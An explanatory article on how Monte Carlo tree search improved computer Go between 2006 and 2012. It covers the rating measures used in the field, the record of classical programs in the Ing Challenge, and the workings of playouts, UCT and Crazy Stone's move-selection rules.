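# How much Monte Carlo tree search improved computer Go, 2006 to 2012

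## How is the strength of a Go program measured?

*Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) reports that programmers spent some thirty years trying to make computers good at Go by writing down what strong players know, and that the programs never got past the level of a weak amateur. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, judges a move by playing thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and growing a tree of the moves that do best in them. By 2012 the best programs had improved on the full-size board from about 6 kyu, the rank of a middling amateur, to about 5 dan, the rank of a very strong one.

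How much Go programs improved depends on the measure. People in the field used four: ranks that programs earned against humans on the Go server KGS, handicap matches against strong players, win rates against the free program GNU Go, and ratings on CGOS, a server where programs play only each other. These measures sometimes give different results, and converting one into another requires assumptions that are less reliable than they seem.

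### The game and its boards

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid. Stones never move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block, and the empty points next to the block are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole block is captured and removed from the board. A block with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in the last free point of either eye would have no liberties, which the rules forbid. Much of the fighting in Go is over whether a group can make two eyes. The game ends when both players pass, and the player with more territory wins. White receives a few extra points, called komi, to make up for Black moving first.

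A Go program's rating means very little unless the board size is given. The standard board has 19 lines each way and 361 points. Players also use a 9×9 board with 81 points, which programmers have long liked because a game lasts perhaps 40 or 50 moves. On the full board, Gelly and Silver note, the effect of a single move may not show until 50 or 100 moves later. So a program can compete with professionals on 9×9 and still need several free stones from them on 19×19, as was roughly true of the best programs in 2010.

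### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. There is no rank between 1 kyu and 1 dan, so they are one grade apart. The number of grades between a kyu rank and a dan rank is therefore the sum of the two numbers minus one. For example, 6 kyu is six grades below 1 dan and ten below 5 dan.

The difference between two players' grades indicates the handicap that should let them win equally often. The weaker player takes Black and places about one extra stone for each grade of difference before White's first move. In theory, a ten-grade gain means that a 2012 program could have given its 2006 predecessor ten stones and still won only half the games, although the customary maximum handicap is nine.

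Professionals have their own scale, from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much narrower steps than the amateur scale. How the two scales line up is a matter of convention. The European Go Database, which computes the official European ratings, provisionally treats a 1 dan professional as equal to a 7 dan amateur and counts each further professional grade as 0.3 of an amateur grade.

### Elo points

Programs that play hundreds of games against each other usually get an Elo rating instead of a rank. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected share of wins. In the form that CGOS uses,

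P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Take a program rated 2000 against GNU Go at 1800. The exponent is (1800 − 2000) / 400 = −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and 1 / 1.32 is about 0.76. The program should win 76 games in 100. A lead of 500 points gives 95 in 100.

The formula makes the strong assumption that rating differences add up along a chain of opponents. *Elo Win Probability Calculator* (Labelle, 2016) gives an example. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in each pairing, so A should beat C at odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. This need not hold in Go, because A may have a weakness that C exploits and B doesn't.

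### How many Elo points make a grade?

A difference of one grade corresponds to more Elo points among stronger players, because they are more consistent and so win more often with the same one-stone advantage. In the European Go Database's table, the chance of beating someone one grade stronger is 31.7% for a 6 kyu player, 26.9% for a 1 dan and 22.3% for a 5 dan. Under the Elo formula, those chances correspond to gaps of about 134, 174 and 217 points.

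Labelle collected the values that other rating systems imply, and they vary widely. Pandanet IGS, in the table below, is another online Go server.

| Rating system | Elo points per grade | Sum of the ten grades from 6 kyu to 5 dan |
|---|---|---|
| Pandanet IGS | about 50 | about 500 |
| European Go Federation | 134 at 6 kyu, rising to 217 at 5 dan | about 1,650 |
| KGS | 148 up to 5 kyu, 226 from 2 dan | 1,700 to 2,200 |
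| American Go Association | about 270 | about 2,700 |

The extreme values deserve less weight than the middle ones. Labelle considers the American constant clearly too high for weak players. The IGS figure also looks like an outlier, but he points out that the median player there is about 4 kyu, and his own curve, drawn using European game results from 2006 to 2015 as a guide, also gives something near 50 points at that level. If he is right, the European and KGS values are too high for kyu players, and the lower half of the climb was worth fewer Elo points than the table suggests. Errors in players' ratings create a bias in the other direction, because they make the stronger side win less often than it would if every rating were accurate, so estimates from real games come out low.

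Labelle derived a more direct figure for dan-level programs: 153 points per stone from 2 to 6 dan on KGS. It is based on handicap games among the MCTS programs Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi, which DeepMind reported in its AlphaGo paper. The figure is somewhat below both the European and the KGS values. A working rate of 130 to 200 points per grade seems reasonable from 6 kyu to 5 dan, though it is less certain at the kyu end.

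### Ranks against people: KGS

KGS is an online server where people play one another and many programs have had accounts. Its rank formula has the same form as Elo's, but uses ranks instead of ratings and a steepness k that depends on the players' strength. The server subtracts one from White's rank for each handicap stone. It then finds the rank that makes a player's actual wins and losses most probable, giving older games less weight, and does this for every player before starting again. KGS's *Rating System Math* shows that handicap games count toward ranks, although *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 survey by MCTS researchers, describes the ranks as based only on even games.

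A KGS rank is the closest measure of what people ordinarily mean by playing strength, because it is based on many games against many humans. It is very unreliable when a player has few games. For example, a player who has only beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu gets a provisional rank of 5 kyu, but KGS gives the plausible range as 8 kyu to 2 kyu. Gelly and Silver avoided this problem by dating a program's rank from the point where it had held that rank for 20 consecutive games.

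They also cautioned that a program's rank can shift with its time limits, which its owner chose. The European Go Database leaves out games under 30 minutes because their results are less consistent, and a program that plays people at blitz speed may rank higher partly because its opponents blunder.

Human opponents also learn. Someone who finds a type of position that a program misjudges can steer for it game after game, and the program's rank will then drop although its code hasn't changed. A newly connected program benefits for a while because opponents haven't yet learned its weaknesses. Programs are unusually easy to exploit this way because they repeat themselves. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, reported a later example between two programs in a mailing-list discussion that Yamashita (2021) opened with *CGOS source on github*. Crazy Stone, running only 15 simulated games per move,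 had beaten a very strong opponent twice, both times through almost the same ladder, a chase of stones across the board.

### Handicap matches and Wedd's conversion

Public matches against strong players attracted the most attention, and they are the hardest to compare. One program gets nine stones from an 8 dan professional, another gets six from a 4 dan. Nick Wedd gathered the well-publicised full-board games between leading programs and people of known rank and put them on a single chart, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. To do so he had to fix some exchange rates:

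- A stone means the same at every level of play, and one amateur grade equals one stone.
- One professional grade equals a third of a stone. A 1 dan professional counts as amateur 6⅓ dan, which puts a 9 dan professional at amateur 9 dan.
- A handicap of n stones is worth n − ½.

The half stone comes from the order of play. In an even game Black moves first, which is worth half a move, and komi cancels that advantage. With n black stones on the board and White to move, Black is n − ½ moves ahead.

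Wedd's own example is from 1997, when three Taiwanese trainee professionals, whom he counts as amateur 6 dan, each gave 11 stones to Handtalk, then the leading program. One trainee won and two lost. A 6 dan who gives away 10½ stones plays at an effective strength between 5 and 6 kyu, and Wedd records this as 6 kyu, with a margin of one stone either way. Three games support only a weak conclusion. The trainees' two losses make it slightly improbable that Handtalk was 7 kyu or weaker, and their one win makes it slightly improbable that it was 5 kyu or stronger.

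He acknowledges that the human ranks come from national and server scales that differ considerably, and that apart from an adjustment for Korean ranks he treats them all alike. He also notes that the program in a match may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its time, and that hardware varied widely. The programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in October 2015.

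A game from 2009 shows how such choices affect the estimate of a program's strength. The MCTS program MoGo, running on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer, beat the 9 dan professional Zhou Junxun after receiving a seven-stone handicap. With that handicap, Zhou was effectively a 2½ dan by Wedd's rates and almost a 3 dan by the European convention for professional ranks. Neither estimate applies to MoGo running on a home computer. The assumption that every handicap stone is worth the same is also least reliable in games with large handicaps like this one, since KGS says the effect of more than a few stones is probably not linear.

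### Win rates against GNU Go and ratings on CGOS

For day-to-day development, programmers needed an opponent that was always available and never changed. They used GNU Go, a free classical program built on patterns and specialised local searches, whose last stable version dates from February 2009. A researcher could play 2,000 games against it overnight or over a few days, change one thing in their own program, and play 2,000 more. This measured small improvements far more precisely than any test involving people.

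A program's win rate against GNU Go hardly measures further progress once the program wins nearly every game. Near an even score, one extra win in a hundred is worth about 7 Elo points, but between 97% and 98% it is worth about 70. A programmer who tests against one opponent all year will also tend to keep changes that exploit that opponent's particular mistakes, which human players may not make.

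CGOS deals with the first problem by supplying many opponents. Its developers built it to test and rate programs on 9×9, and 19×19 games came later. In this period, a program had 5 minutes for a 9×9 game and 20 minutes for a 19×19 game. By convention, GNU Go anchors the scale at 1800 on both boards. A rating of 1800 therefore means that a program is as good as GNU Go on that board, and it doesn't stand for the same human rank on 9×9 as on 19×19. The server also doesn't equalise hardware, so a higher rating may simply reflect a more powerful computer.

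Gelly and Silver tested MoGo both ways on 9×9 in 2007, so the two measures can be compared. The third column below shows the Elo difference implied by its win rate against GNU Go.

| MoGo's computing budget | Wins against GNU Go | Rating implied by those wins | CGOS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 simulated games per move | 69% | 1940 | 1960 |
| 10,000 simulated games per move | 82% | 2060 | 2110 |
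| 10 minutes per game | 92% | 2220 | 2320 |
| 10 minutes per game, improved version | 97% | 2400 | 2480 |

The CGOS rating is higher in every case, by 20 to 100 points. The differences are small and the win rates are rounded, but Coulom described the same effect on a larger scale in the 2021 discussion. Neural-network programs had reached higher ratings on CGOS when older Monte Carlo programs of intermediate strength were also playing there than they could by playing GNU Go directly. When he reconnected Crazy Stone with the same network and hardware as three years earlier, its rating was about 450 points lower. He suspected that the rating fell because the intermediate programs had disappeared, and concluded that the Elo model fits badly when different kinds of program play each other.

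Yamashita, who maintains CGOS, had seen the same problem in human shogi (Japanese chess) ratings. The strongest woman professional had a rating of 1578 when he counted all her games and 1286 when he left out those against other women. Women and men seldom played each other, so ratings earned within one group weren't directly comparable with those earned in the other.

The one broad comparison available suggests that CGOS ratings understate the progress of MCTS programs against people. Gelly and Silver put classical programs at around 1800 on CGOS and the best MCTS programs at over 2500 on standard hardware. On KGS, the two groups were ranked 5 kyu and 4 dan respectively. A gain of 700 points or a little more therefore corresponded to eight grades, or about 90 points a grade, whereas the European table would give about 160. Part of the mismatch may come from stronger machines or different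 time limits on KGS, and part from a European table that overvalues kyu grades. Converting a CGOS gain to grades at a fixed rate can misstate the improvement by a factor of nearly two.

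## How strong were Go programs before 2006, and how fast were they improving?

The classical programs that led the field until 2006 relied on hand-coded Go knowledge. The best known included David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, Chen Zhixing's Handtalk, and GNU Go. A few programmers were already experimenting with simulated games.

### How a classical program chose a move

Most of the work of building a program went into its pattern database. Each pattern paired an arrangement of black stones, white stones and empty points with a move that usually suited it. According to Gelly and Silver, experts typed in many thousands of patterns for a typical database, often over several years. The patterns covered openings, standard corner sequences and common tactical tricks. Wherever a pattern matched the board, the program added the pattern's move to its list of candidates.

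The program also had to determine which stones were safe, so it ran local searches, each confined to one block or group. It tried an attacking move, then the possible defences, then further attacks, until it either captured the group or found that the group could escape or make two eyes. A program could tell whether a group was alive, dead or undecided by running the search twice, once with each side moving first. The urgent moves are usually around undecided groups.

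Programs differed in how they then compared the candidates. Many Faces tried some of them in a whole-board search and scored the resulting positions with a formula that used the local search results. GNU Go checked which blocks it could capture, which groups it could connect and where it could make eyes, and from that estimated what each legal move would gain. Capturing six white stones, for example, gains about 12 points, because White loses six points and Black gains six. Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, writes in *Counting the Score* that many early programs picked moves without ever evaluating the full board.

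### Why chess-style search failed

Strong chess programs relied on alpha-beta search. This method searches through legal moves and replies to some depth, scores the resulting positions, and skips sequences that can't affect the choice of move. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million possible sequences of four moves. From an empty 19×19 Go board, there are about 17 billion. Skipping sequences reduces both numbers, but Go's remains far larger.

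Scoring the final positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program gets a useful rough score by counting pieces, since a player who is a rook ahead usually wins. Gelly and Silver consider such simple measures almost useless in Go. Both sides have about the same number of stones on the board, and the score depends on which stones are alive and how much territory they surround. A program needs its local searches to determine this, and they make each evaluation so slow that it can examine only a few full-board positions. *Computer go* (2001), a survey of the field, concluded that the standard AI methods for games helped Go programs but couldn't produce a strong one.

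Misjudging whether a single group was alive could also ruin a program's estimate of the score. Suppose a black group and its eyes cover 20 points. Under Chinese rules, which count living stones as well as the empty points they surround, Black gets those 20 points if the group lives and White gets them if it dies. Getting this wrong therefore shifts the estimate by 40 points, when komi is only about 7. The program may also misjudge the neighbouring white stones, whose safety can depend on whether the black group is dead.

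Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the board holds many groups. If a program judges each of ten groups correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right in only 35% of positions. Searching more positions doesn't necessarily help, because the program chooses the line with the highest score, and sometimes that score is high only because the program has misjudged an enemy group as dead.

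Even the best programs lost games this way. Handtalk dominated computer Go from 1993 to 1997. *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000* analyses one of its rare defeats, against Many Faces in Taipei in 1994. Handtalk made two decisive mistakes about groups, and because of one of them, at move 99, it lost all its stones at the bottom of the board.

A stronger human could provoke such mistakes deliberately. In August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, Müller gave Many Faces a 29-stone handicap and won by six points, a few months before the same program won the Ing Cup, the leading computer tournament. *Two Representative Computer Go Games* (Müller, 2001) describes how he did it. He complicated the bottom left corner until the black group there had only one eye, and the program then wasted many moves trying to rescue it. He later cut off a second group in the lower right. It seemed to have two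 safe eyes, but the two areas depended on each other, and he killed the group by attacking both at once. Local searches that treat each area separately will miss such a threat. Müller thought most of the program's moves were reasonable, and that its main fault was fighting a stronger player on even terms when slow, very safe moves would have protected its lead.

### The Ing Challenge

The best record of progress before 2000 comes from the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which sponsored a yearly computer tournament from 1985 to 2000. The winning program then played young humans, usually three trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan, and received a large handicap. If it won at least two of the three games, its author collected a prize and the next challenge used a smaller handicap. The prizes began at 100,000 Taiwanese dollars for a win with a 17-stone handicap and rose to 40 million for a win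 without a handicap.

The table is based on Wedd's list of games on computer-go.info. The last column uses his exchange rates from the previous section to show how strong a program would have to be to win half its games at that handicap. A rank of 5½ kyu lies between 5 and 6 kyu.

| Year | Program | Handicap | Opponents | Program's wins | Break-even rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Goliath | 17 | a 16-year-old 6 dan | 0 of 1 | 11½ kyu |
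| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | three 5 dans | 3 of 3 | 12½ kyu |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | three 5 dans | 0 of 3 | 10½ kyu |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | three 12-year-old 3 dans | 1 of 3 | 12½ kyu |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | three top youth players | 0 of 3 | uncertain |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | 9½ kyu if they were 6 dan |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 2 of 3 | 7½ kyu if they were 6 dan |
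| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | three young players | 0 of 3 | 5½ kyu if they were 6 dan |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | three trainees, about 6 dan | 2 of 3 | 5½ kyu |
| 1998–2000 | Many Faces, Go4++, Wulu | 9 | three trainees each year, about 6 dan | 0 of 9 | 3½ kyu |

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, interprets these results as uneven progress of a bit under one stone a year. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and for another three years it didn't change. The rules of the challenge exaggerated both the jump and the plateau, because handicaps went down two stones at a time and a one-stone improvement might not change the record.

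The jump in 1995 may also be partly due to who was playing. Go Intellect won the 1994 tournament on a tiebreak, so it played the challenge that year instead of Handtalk, which was generally the stronger program. In 1995 Handtalk played against children of nine and ten, whose ranks are an unreliable measure of their strength because a young player's official rank can be well out of date. When six-year-old Liao Xingwen came to England for the Mind Sports Olympiad around 2000, his hosts had heard that he was 2 dan, but after watching him play they rated him 4 dan by European standards.

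The overall trend is better supported than any single step. Goliath won with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and Handtalk won with 11 stones in 1997, a drop of six stones in six years. Allowing for the slightly stronger opponents in 1997, the gain was seven grades, or about 1.2 a year. Measured from Goliath's loss with 17 stones in 1989, the gain was at least six stones in eight years, or 0.75 a year. From 1991 to 2000, it must have been less than eight stones in nine years, because no program ever won with nine.

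### Why other games give much lower ranks

Other handicap games from the same years suggest that the programs were far weaker. In July 1997, four months before Handtalk beat two of the three trainees with 11 stones, the professional 1 dan Janice Kim gave Handtalk 25 stones and still won. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* gives the margin as "only a few points". At Wedd's exchange rates, that narrow loss puts Handtalk at about 19 kyu, while the Ing games put it between 5 and 6 kyu. Müller beat Many Faces after giving it 29 stones, which puts the program at about 24 kyu, although he describes himself as 6 dan and Wedd lists him as 5 dan. Müller later recalled that he and Fotland had chosen 29 stones with Kim's game in mind.

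A handicap stone isn't worth a full grade to a program that already has 20 of them. The program has more stones than it can use, and it loses several with every group that is captured. Wedd leaves games with 18 stones or more off his computer-go.info chart. The same problem probably affects the 11-stone games to a lesser degree, which would make Handtalk stronger than the conversion from stones to grades suggests.

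Programs did worse against people who had played them often. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, beat Handtalk after giving it 17 stones, which would make the program weaker than 20 kyu. He had learned its weaknesses over many games. He also played the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the tournament one, but Wedd thinks Gailly's practice mattered more. Wedd estimates that someone who keeps playing the same program can improve by nine stones or more against it. The trainees had no such practice, so Handtalk's wins in 1997 overstate its strength.

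Earlier estimates of strength are mostly educated guesses. Grace plotted two sets of them, one from Fotland and one from the Go wiki Sensei's Library. Fotland warned that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ranks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the guesses as evidence that programs had passed the level of a human beginner by 1987, at most 19 years after the first Go program. The guesses are too imprecise to show whether programs improved by half a grade or a grade and a half in any particular year.

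### Did progress stop after 1997?

Taken at face value, the reported ranks put the best programs of 2006 at most one grade above Handtalk nine years earlier. Wedd's conversion gives Handtalk about 6 kyu in November 1997. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives the same rank for the best classical programs on KGS just before MCTS, while Gelly and Silver put them at 5 kyu.

These ranks come from very different evidence. Handtalk earned its 6 kyu in only three handicap games against players who hardly knew it. A program that held the same rank on KGS, where opponents could play it repeatedly and exploit its weaknesses, may well have been stronger. The two rank scales also may not match.

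Luck could account for another grade. If Handtalk was really 7 kyu in 1997, a grade and a half below the break-even rank, it had about a one in seven chance of winning at least two of its three games, based on the European table's 134 Elo points per grade. At 50 points per grade, which Labelle thinks is closer to the truth for kyu players, the chance rises to about one in three.

The nine defeats between 1998 and 2000 are better evidence of a slowdown. If the leading programs had stayed at 5½ kyu, each would have had about an 18% chance of winning a game with nine stones, again at 134 points per grade, and the chance of losing all nine games would have been about 17%. If they had kept gaining 0.9 grades a year, they would have been slightly better than 3 kyu by late 2000, and the chance of nine losses would have been about 0.3%. At 50 points per grade, the chances of nine losses are about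 2% with no progress and 0.2% with continued progress. At either rate, steady improvement explains the defeats less well than no progress does. Because nine losses would be unlikely at 50 points per grade even with no progress, the defeats also suggest that the programs were somewhat weaker than 5½ kyu, which fits the suspicion that the 1997 result overstated their strength.

Two games that Liao played around 2000 against Go4++, the winner of the 1999 Ing Cup, support the same conclusion. He won the even game by 54½ points, then gave the program nine stones and won by seven. A nine-stone handicap should make an even game between a 4 dan and a player of about 5½ kyu, so Go4++ was probably no stronger than that. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* tentatively suggests 8 kyu. If 8 kyu was right, the best classical programs gained about two grades by 2006.

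After the Ing Challenge ended, few public games could show whether programs were improving. Many Faces beat a Korean trainee in 2001 and a 13-year-old of perhaps 6 dan in 2005, each in a single game with a 15-stone handicap. A program of about 9½ kyu has an even chance against a 6 dan at that handicap, so neither win would have been surprising in 1997. The boy was also nervous in front of an audience and gave away many points in the endgame.

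Grace also charted the KGS ranks of programs that entered the server's tournaments in 2005 and 2006. But many entrants had no rank, their hardware varied, and two years is too short to show a slow trend.

Faster computers don't seem to have made up for the lack of new ideas. According to computer-go.info, competitors at the 1998 Ing Cup in London used PCs with 266 MHz processors. Much faster machines were available by 2006, but Wedd says that more processor power did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006.

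According to Grace, Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades to 2013. Because this is an average over a long period, it doesn't rule out a stall just before MCTS followed by faster progress.

### Two baselines

A reasonable baseline for the 1990s is an improvement of 0.9 grades a year. This agrees with Grace's reading and lies between the lower and higher rates consistent with the Ing results. It is somewhat high for the decade as a whole because the programs' measured gains came before 1998, so comparisons that use it will tend to understate how much faster programs improved with MCTS.

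From about 2000 to 2006, the best estimate of Go programs' yearly improvement is close to zero. Even if Go4++ was only 8 kyu around 2000 and the best classical programs reached 6 kyu in 2006, they gained only two grades, or about a third of a grade a year. At 0.9 grades a year, they would have gained more than five.

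## How does Monte Carlo tree search choose a move?

A program that plays a position out to the end doesn't have to judge which groups are alive, because it only scores finished games. Programmers had tried this for more than a decade before 2006, but they had no good way to combine the simulated games, or playouts, with a search tree.

### Playouts without a tree

In 1990 Bruce Abramson proposed valuing a position by the average result of random play from it, and tried the idea on a small Othello board. Bernd Brügmann, a physicist, wrote the first Go program based on random games and described it in *Monte Carlo Go* (1993). His program, Gobble, played several hundred nearly random games from the current position and counted the score of each. It valued a move by the average score of all the games in which the player had made that move at any point. MoGo's programmers later used the same shortcut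 inside a search tree, under the name RAVE. As the averages became more reliable, Gobble made its simulated players less random and more likely to start with the moves that had scored best. Brügmann took this gradual reduction in randomness from simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the slow cooling of metals.

Gobble's only Go knowledge beyond the rules was a ban on filling its own eyes. Without the ban, random players would keep killing their own safe groups and the games would never end. After twenty games against Many Faces of Go, Brügmann put Gobble at about 25 kyu on 9×9, somewhat better than a human beginner. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) says that people in the field didn't take the idea seriously.

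Between 2000 and 2005 a group in Paris took up Monte Carlo Go again. Coulom names Bernard Helmstetter, Tristan Cazenave and Bruno Bouzy, whom Guillaume Chaslot joined in 2005. Bouzy and Helmstetter simplified the method in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go* (2003). In its basic form, a program plays a fixed number of completely random games after each legal move and picks the move with the highest average score. Adding simulated annealing gained their program Oleg only 1.6 points a game, about the margin of error. On a 9×9 board, Oleg and its sister program Olga lost to GNU Go by more than 30 points a game, but they were about level with Indigo, a classical program that Bouzy had worked on for years.

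### Why averaging random games works in Go

Random playouts work better in Go than in chess, where they reveal little about a position. In Go, they still roughly reflect which stones are safe. A group with two eyes survives every playout, while a lone stone deep in enemy territory dies in most of them. The average score therefore includes an estimate of who controls each part of the board, although the program never calculates this explicitly.

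Averaging over playouts also reduces the errors that made classical programs play badly. In the earlier example, a program that misjudged a 20-point black group was wrong by 40 points. If the group lives in 60% of playouts, it adds 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4 points to Black's average. That is still wrong, but by 16 points if the group really lives or 24 if it dies, instead of 40.

Another reason, according to Brügmann, is that fights in Go are more local than in chess, so a move that saves a group tends to be good whenever a player makes it. Games that include the move score better on average, even if the other moves are mostly noise. When Gobble played 10,000 games from an empty 9×9 board, moves around the centre scored about 5 points and the corners 1 or 2, which matches what beginners learn.

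Randomness also protects against repeated errors. Suppose a simple set of rules picks a good move in 90% of positions and a bad one in the rest. If the rules always pick the same move in a given position, every playout from there is the same game, with the same blunders. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* explains that random variation spreads such errors out. This variation also separates positions that are easy to win from those that can be won only with perfect play, which is useful against opponents who make mistakes.

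An accurate average requires many games. Bouzy and Helmstetter found that the scores of random 9×9 games typically vary by about 45 points either way. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so 100 games leave an error of about 4.5 points and 10,000 leave 0.45. Giving 10,000 games to each of the 81 moves on an empty board takes 810,000 games. Oleg played about 10,000 games a second, so it would have needed 81 seconds to choose one move.

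### What the average misses

More playouts reduce only the random part of the error. Bouzy and Helmstetter found that the program Oleg was 12.7 points per game stronger with 10,000 playouts per move than with 1,000, but increasing the number to 100,000 added only 3.2 points. Much of the remaining error arises because the opponent replies at random in the playouts.

Suppose Black can make a threat to which White has 50 legal replies. One reply refutes it and leaves Black winning 10% of playouts. After any of the others, Black wins 90%. If White replies at random, Black's average is (49 × 90% + 10%) / 50, or about 88%. Black will therefore prefer the threat to a sound move that wins 60%, and running more playouts won't correct this. Brügmann found Gobble's games full of such pointless threats, which would work only if the opponent failed to notice them.

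As a remedy, Bouzy and Helmstetter tried averaging the playouts separately for each white reply and assuming that White picks the best one, but both of their programs got slightly worse, by 2.1 and 2.4 points a game. They suspected that this happened because the highest of many noisy averages is often highest only by chance. When they took eleven moves that were all really worth 0, with estimates that were typically off by 1 point, the highest estimate averaged 1.58. The overestimate almost disappeared only when one move was really better than the rest by about four times the typical error.

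A program therefore needs many playouts to measure White's good replies accurately, and doesn't have time to run as many for the other 49. But it doesn't know in advance which replies are good.

### The four steps

MCTS solves this by using the results so far to decide where the next playout should go. It keeps a tree of positions in memory, starting with only the current one, and records for each move how many playouts have passed through it and how many of them were wins. Each new playout has four steps:

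1. Descent: the program follows moves down the tree from the current position. At each position it picks the move with the highest score for the player whose turn it is.
2. Playout: on reaching a position outside the tree, it plays random or partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Update: it adds the result to the record of every move it followed in the tree.
4. Growth: it adds the first new position of the playout to the tree.

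The program repeats these steps until its time runs out. It then plays the move with the highest win rate or, in many programs, the move with the most playouts, which is less likely to rank first because of a few lucky results. Each playout immediately updates the whole path, so the program can stop at any time and still have a usable move.

In the example of the threat, White's replies soon stop being random. The refutation wins far more often for White than the other replies do, so the descent chooses it more and more often. Once 9,000 of 10,000 playouts have gone to the refutation, Black's average for the threat is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. That is still above the true 10%, but low enough that Black now prefers the sound move. The same happens at every level of the tree, so Black's answers to White's replies improve too.

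### The UCT score

The program has to score moves during the descent in a way that favours good ones without giving up too early on the rest. If it always followed the highest win rate, a good move that lost its first playout might never get another. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated this as a bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may be better. They applied a known solution, called UCB1, separately at every position in the tree, and named the result UCT. The score of a move is

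score = W/N + c·√(ln N_total / N)

where

- N is the number of playouts that have gone through the move,
- W is how many of them the player to move won,
- N_total is the number of playouts through all the moves from that position,
- ln is the natural logarithm, and
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move and grows slowly while it tries other moves.

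In a position with three moves that have won 6 of 10, 5 of 10 and 2 of 4 playouts, N_total is 24 and ln 24 is about 3.18. With c = 1, the first move scores 0.6 + √(3.18/10), or 1.16. The third has won less often but has had only four playouts, so it scores 0.5 + √(3.18/4), or 1.39, and the program tries it next. The table shows what happens if the third move loses its next two playouts.

| Playouts so far | First move | Second move | Third move | Next to be tried |
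|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6/10, score 1.16 | 5/10, score 1.06 | 2/4, score 1.39 | third |
| 25 | 6/10, score 1.17 | 5/10, score 1.07 | 2/5, score 1.20 | third |
| 26 | 6/10, score 1.17 | 5/10, score 1.07 | 2/6, score 1.07 | first |

If the first move reaches 9 wins in 15 playouts while the other moves get no more playouts, its score falls to 1.08 and the third move's rises to 1.09, so the program tries the third move again. A move without any playouts has an infinite bonus, so plain UCT tries every legal move once before it repeats any. That takes 361 playouts on an empty full-size board.

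W is the number of wins, whatever the margin. Bouzy's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) for Computer Go* reports that a version of his program that counted wins won about 65% of its games against a version that averaged points. A program that counts wins will give up territory to make a half-point victory safer. Programmers usually set c by experiment.

### Coulom's rules in Crazy Stone

Coulom's Crazy Stone, the first Go program to use MCTS, had different rules for choosing and valuing moves. He published them in 2006 in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, partly as an alternative to the pruning in Bouzy's programs.

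Olga gave each move at least 100 playouts and calculated a plausible range for its value. If the whole range lay below another move's, Olga dropped the move permanently. Making the ranges eight times as wide improved Olga's play by 9 points on a 9×9 board, but lengthened a game from 10 minutes to 150. Bouzy also used pruning in a tree search that went one level deeper at a time and kept only the moves that looked best. Coulom considered this dangerous, because a move's average changes as the search below it improves. A move can look bad until the program finds the strong follow-up that makes it work, and a pruning program may discard the move before finding that follow-up.

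Crazy Stone never discarded a move. It drew moves at random, and the more likely a move was to be better than the current favourite, the more often it came up. Apart from a small added term, the weight of a move was

weight = exp(−2.4 · (μ₀ − μ) / √(2(σ₀² + σ²)))

where μ₀ and μ are the estimated scores of the favourite and the other move, and σ₀² and σ² are the variances of those estimates. Suppose the favourite is worth 5 points and the other move 3. If both variances are 1, the other move gets a weight of exp(−2.4), or about 0.09, against 1 for the favourite. If both are 4, so that the estimates are less certain, its weight is 0.30. The added term kept every weight above zero and gave a boost to moves that threatened an immediate capture, since the value of such a move may not show until the follow-up.

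Coulom had considered bandit methods but thought they fitted the problem imperfectly. They assume that each slot machine's average payout stays the same, whereas a move's average result changes as the tree below it grows. They are also designed to keep the number of bad choices low, but a bad choice inside a simulation wastes only a little time, and the program only needs to play a good move at the end. Domshlak and Feldman later argued in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best form of MCTS for choosing a single move.

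His other rule concerned the value that a position passes up the tree. The average of all its playouts underestimates the position for the player to move, because it includes playouts of inferior moves. The value of the best-looking move overestimates it, for the same reason that Bouzy and Helmstetter's two-move search had failed. Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions from Crazy Stone's games against itself. The table gives some of the mean errors in points, with the typical error size (root mean square) in brackets.

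| Playouts | Average of all playouts | Value of the best move | Coulom's "Mix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.3 (6.4) | +37.0 (41.7) | −1.4 (5.3) |
| 1,024 | −4.9 (6.3) | +7.9 (9.5) | +0.1 (3.1) |
| 8,192 | −0.6 (2.2) | +1.5 (2.8) | +0.3 (1.9) |
| 65,536 | −0.5 (2.0) | +0.2 (1.8) | 0.0 (1.7) |
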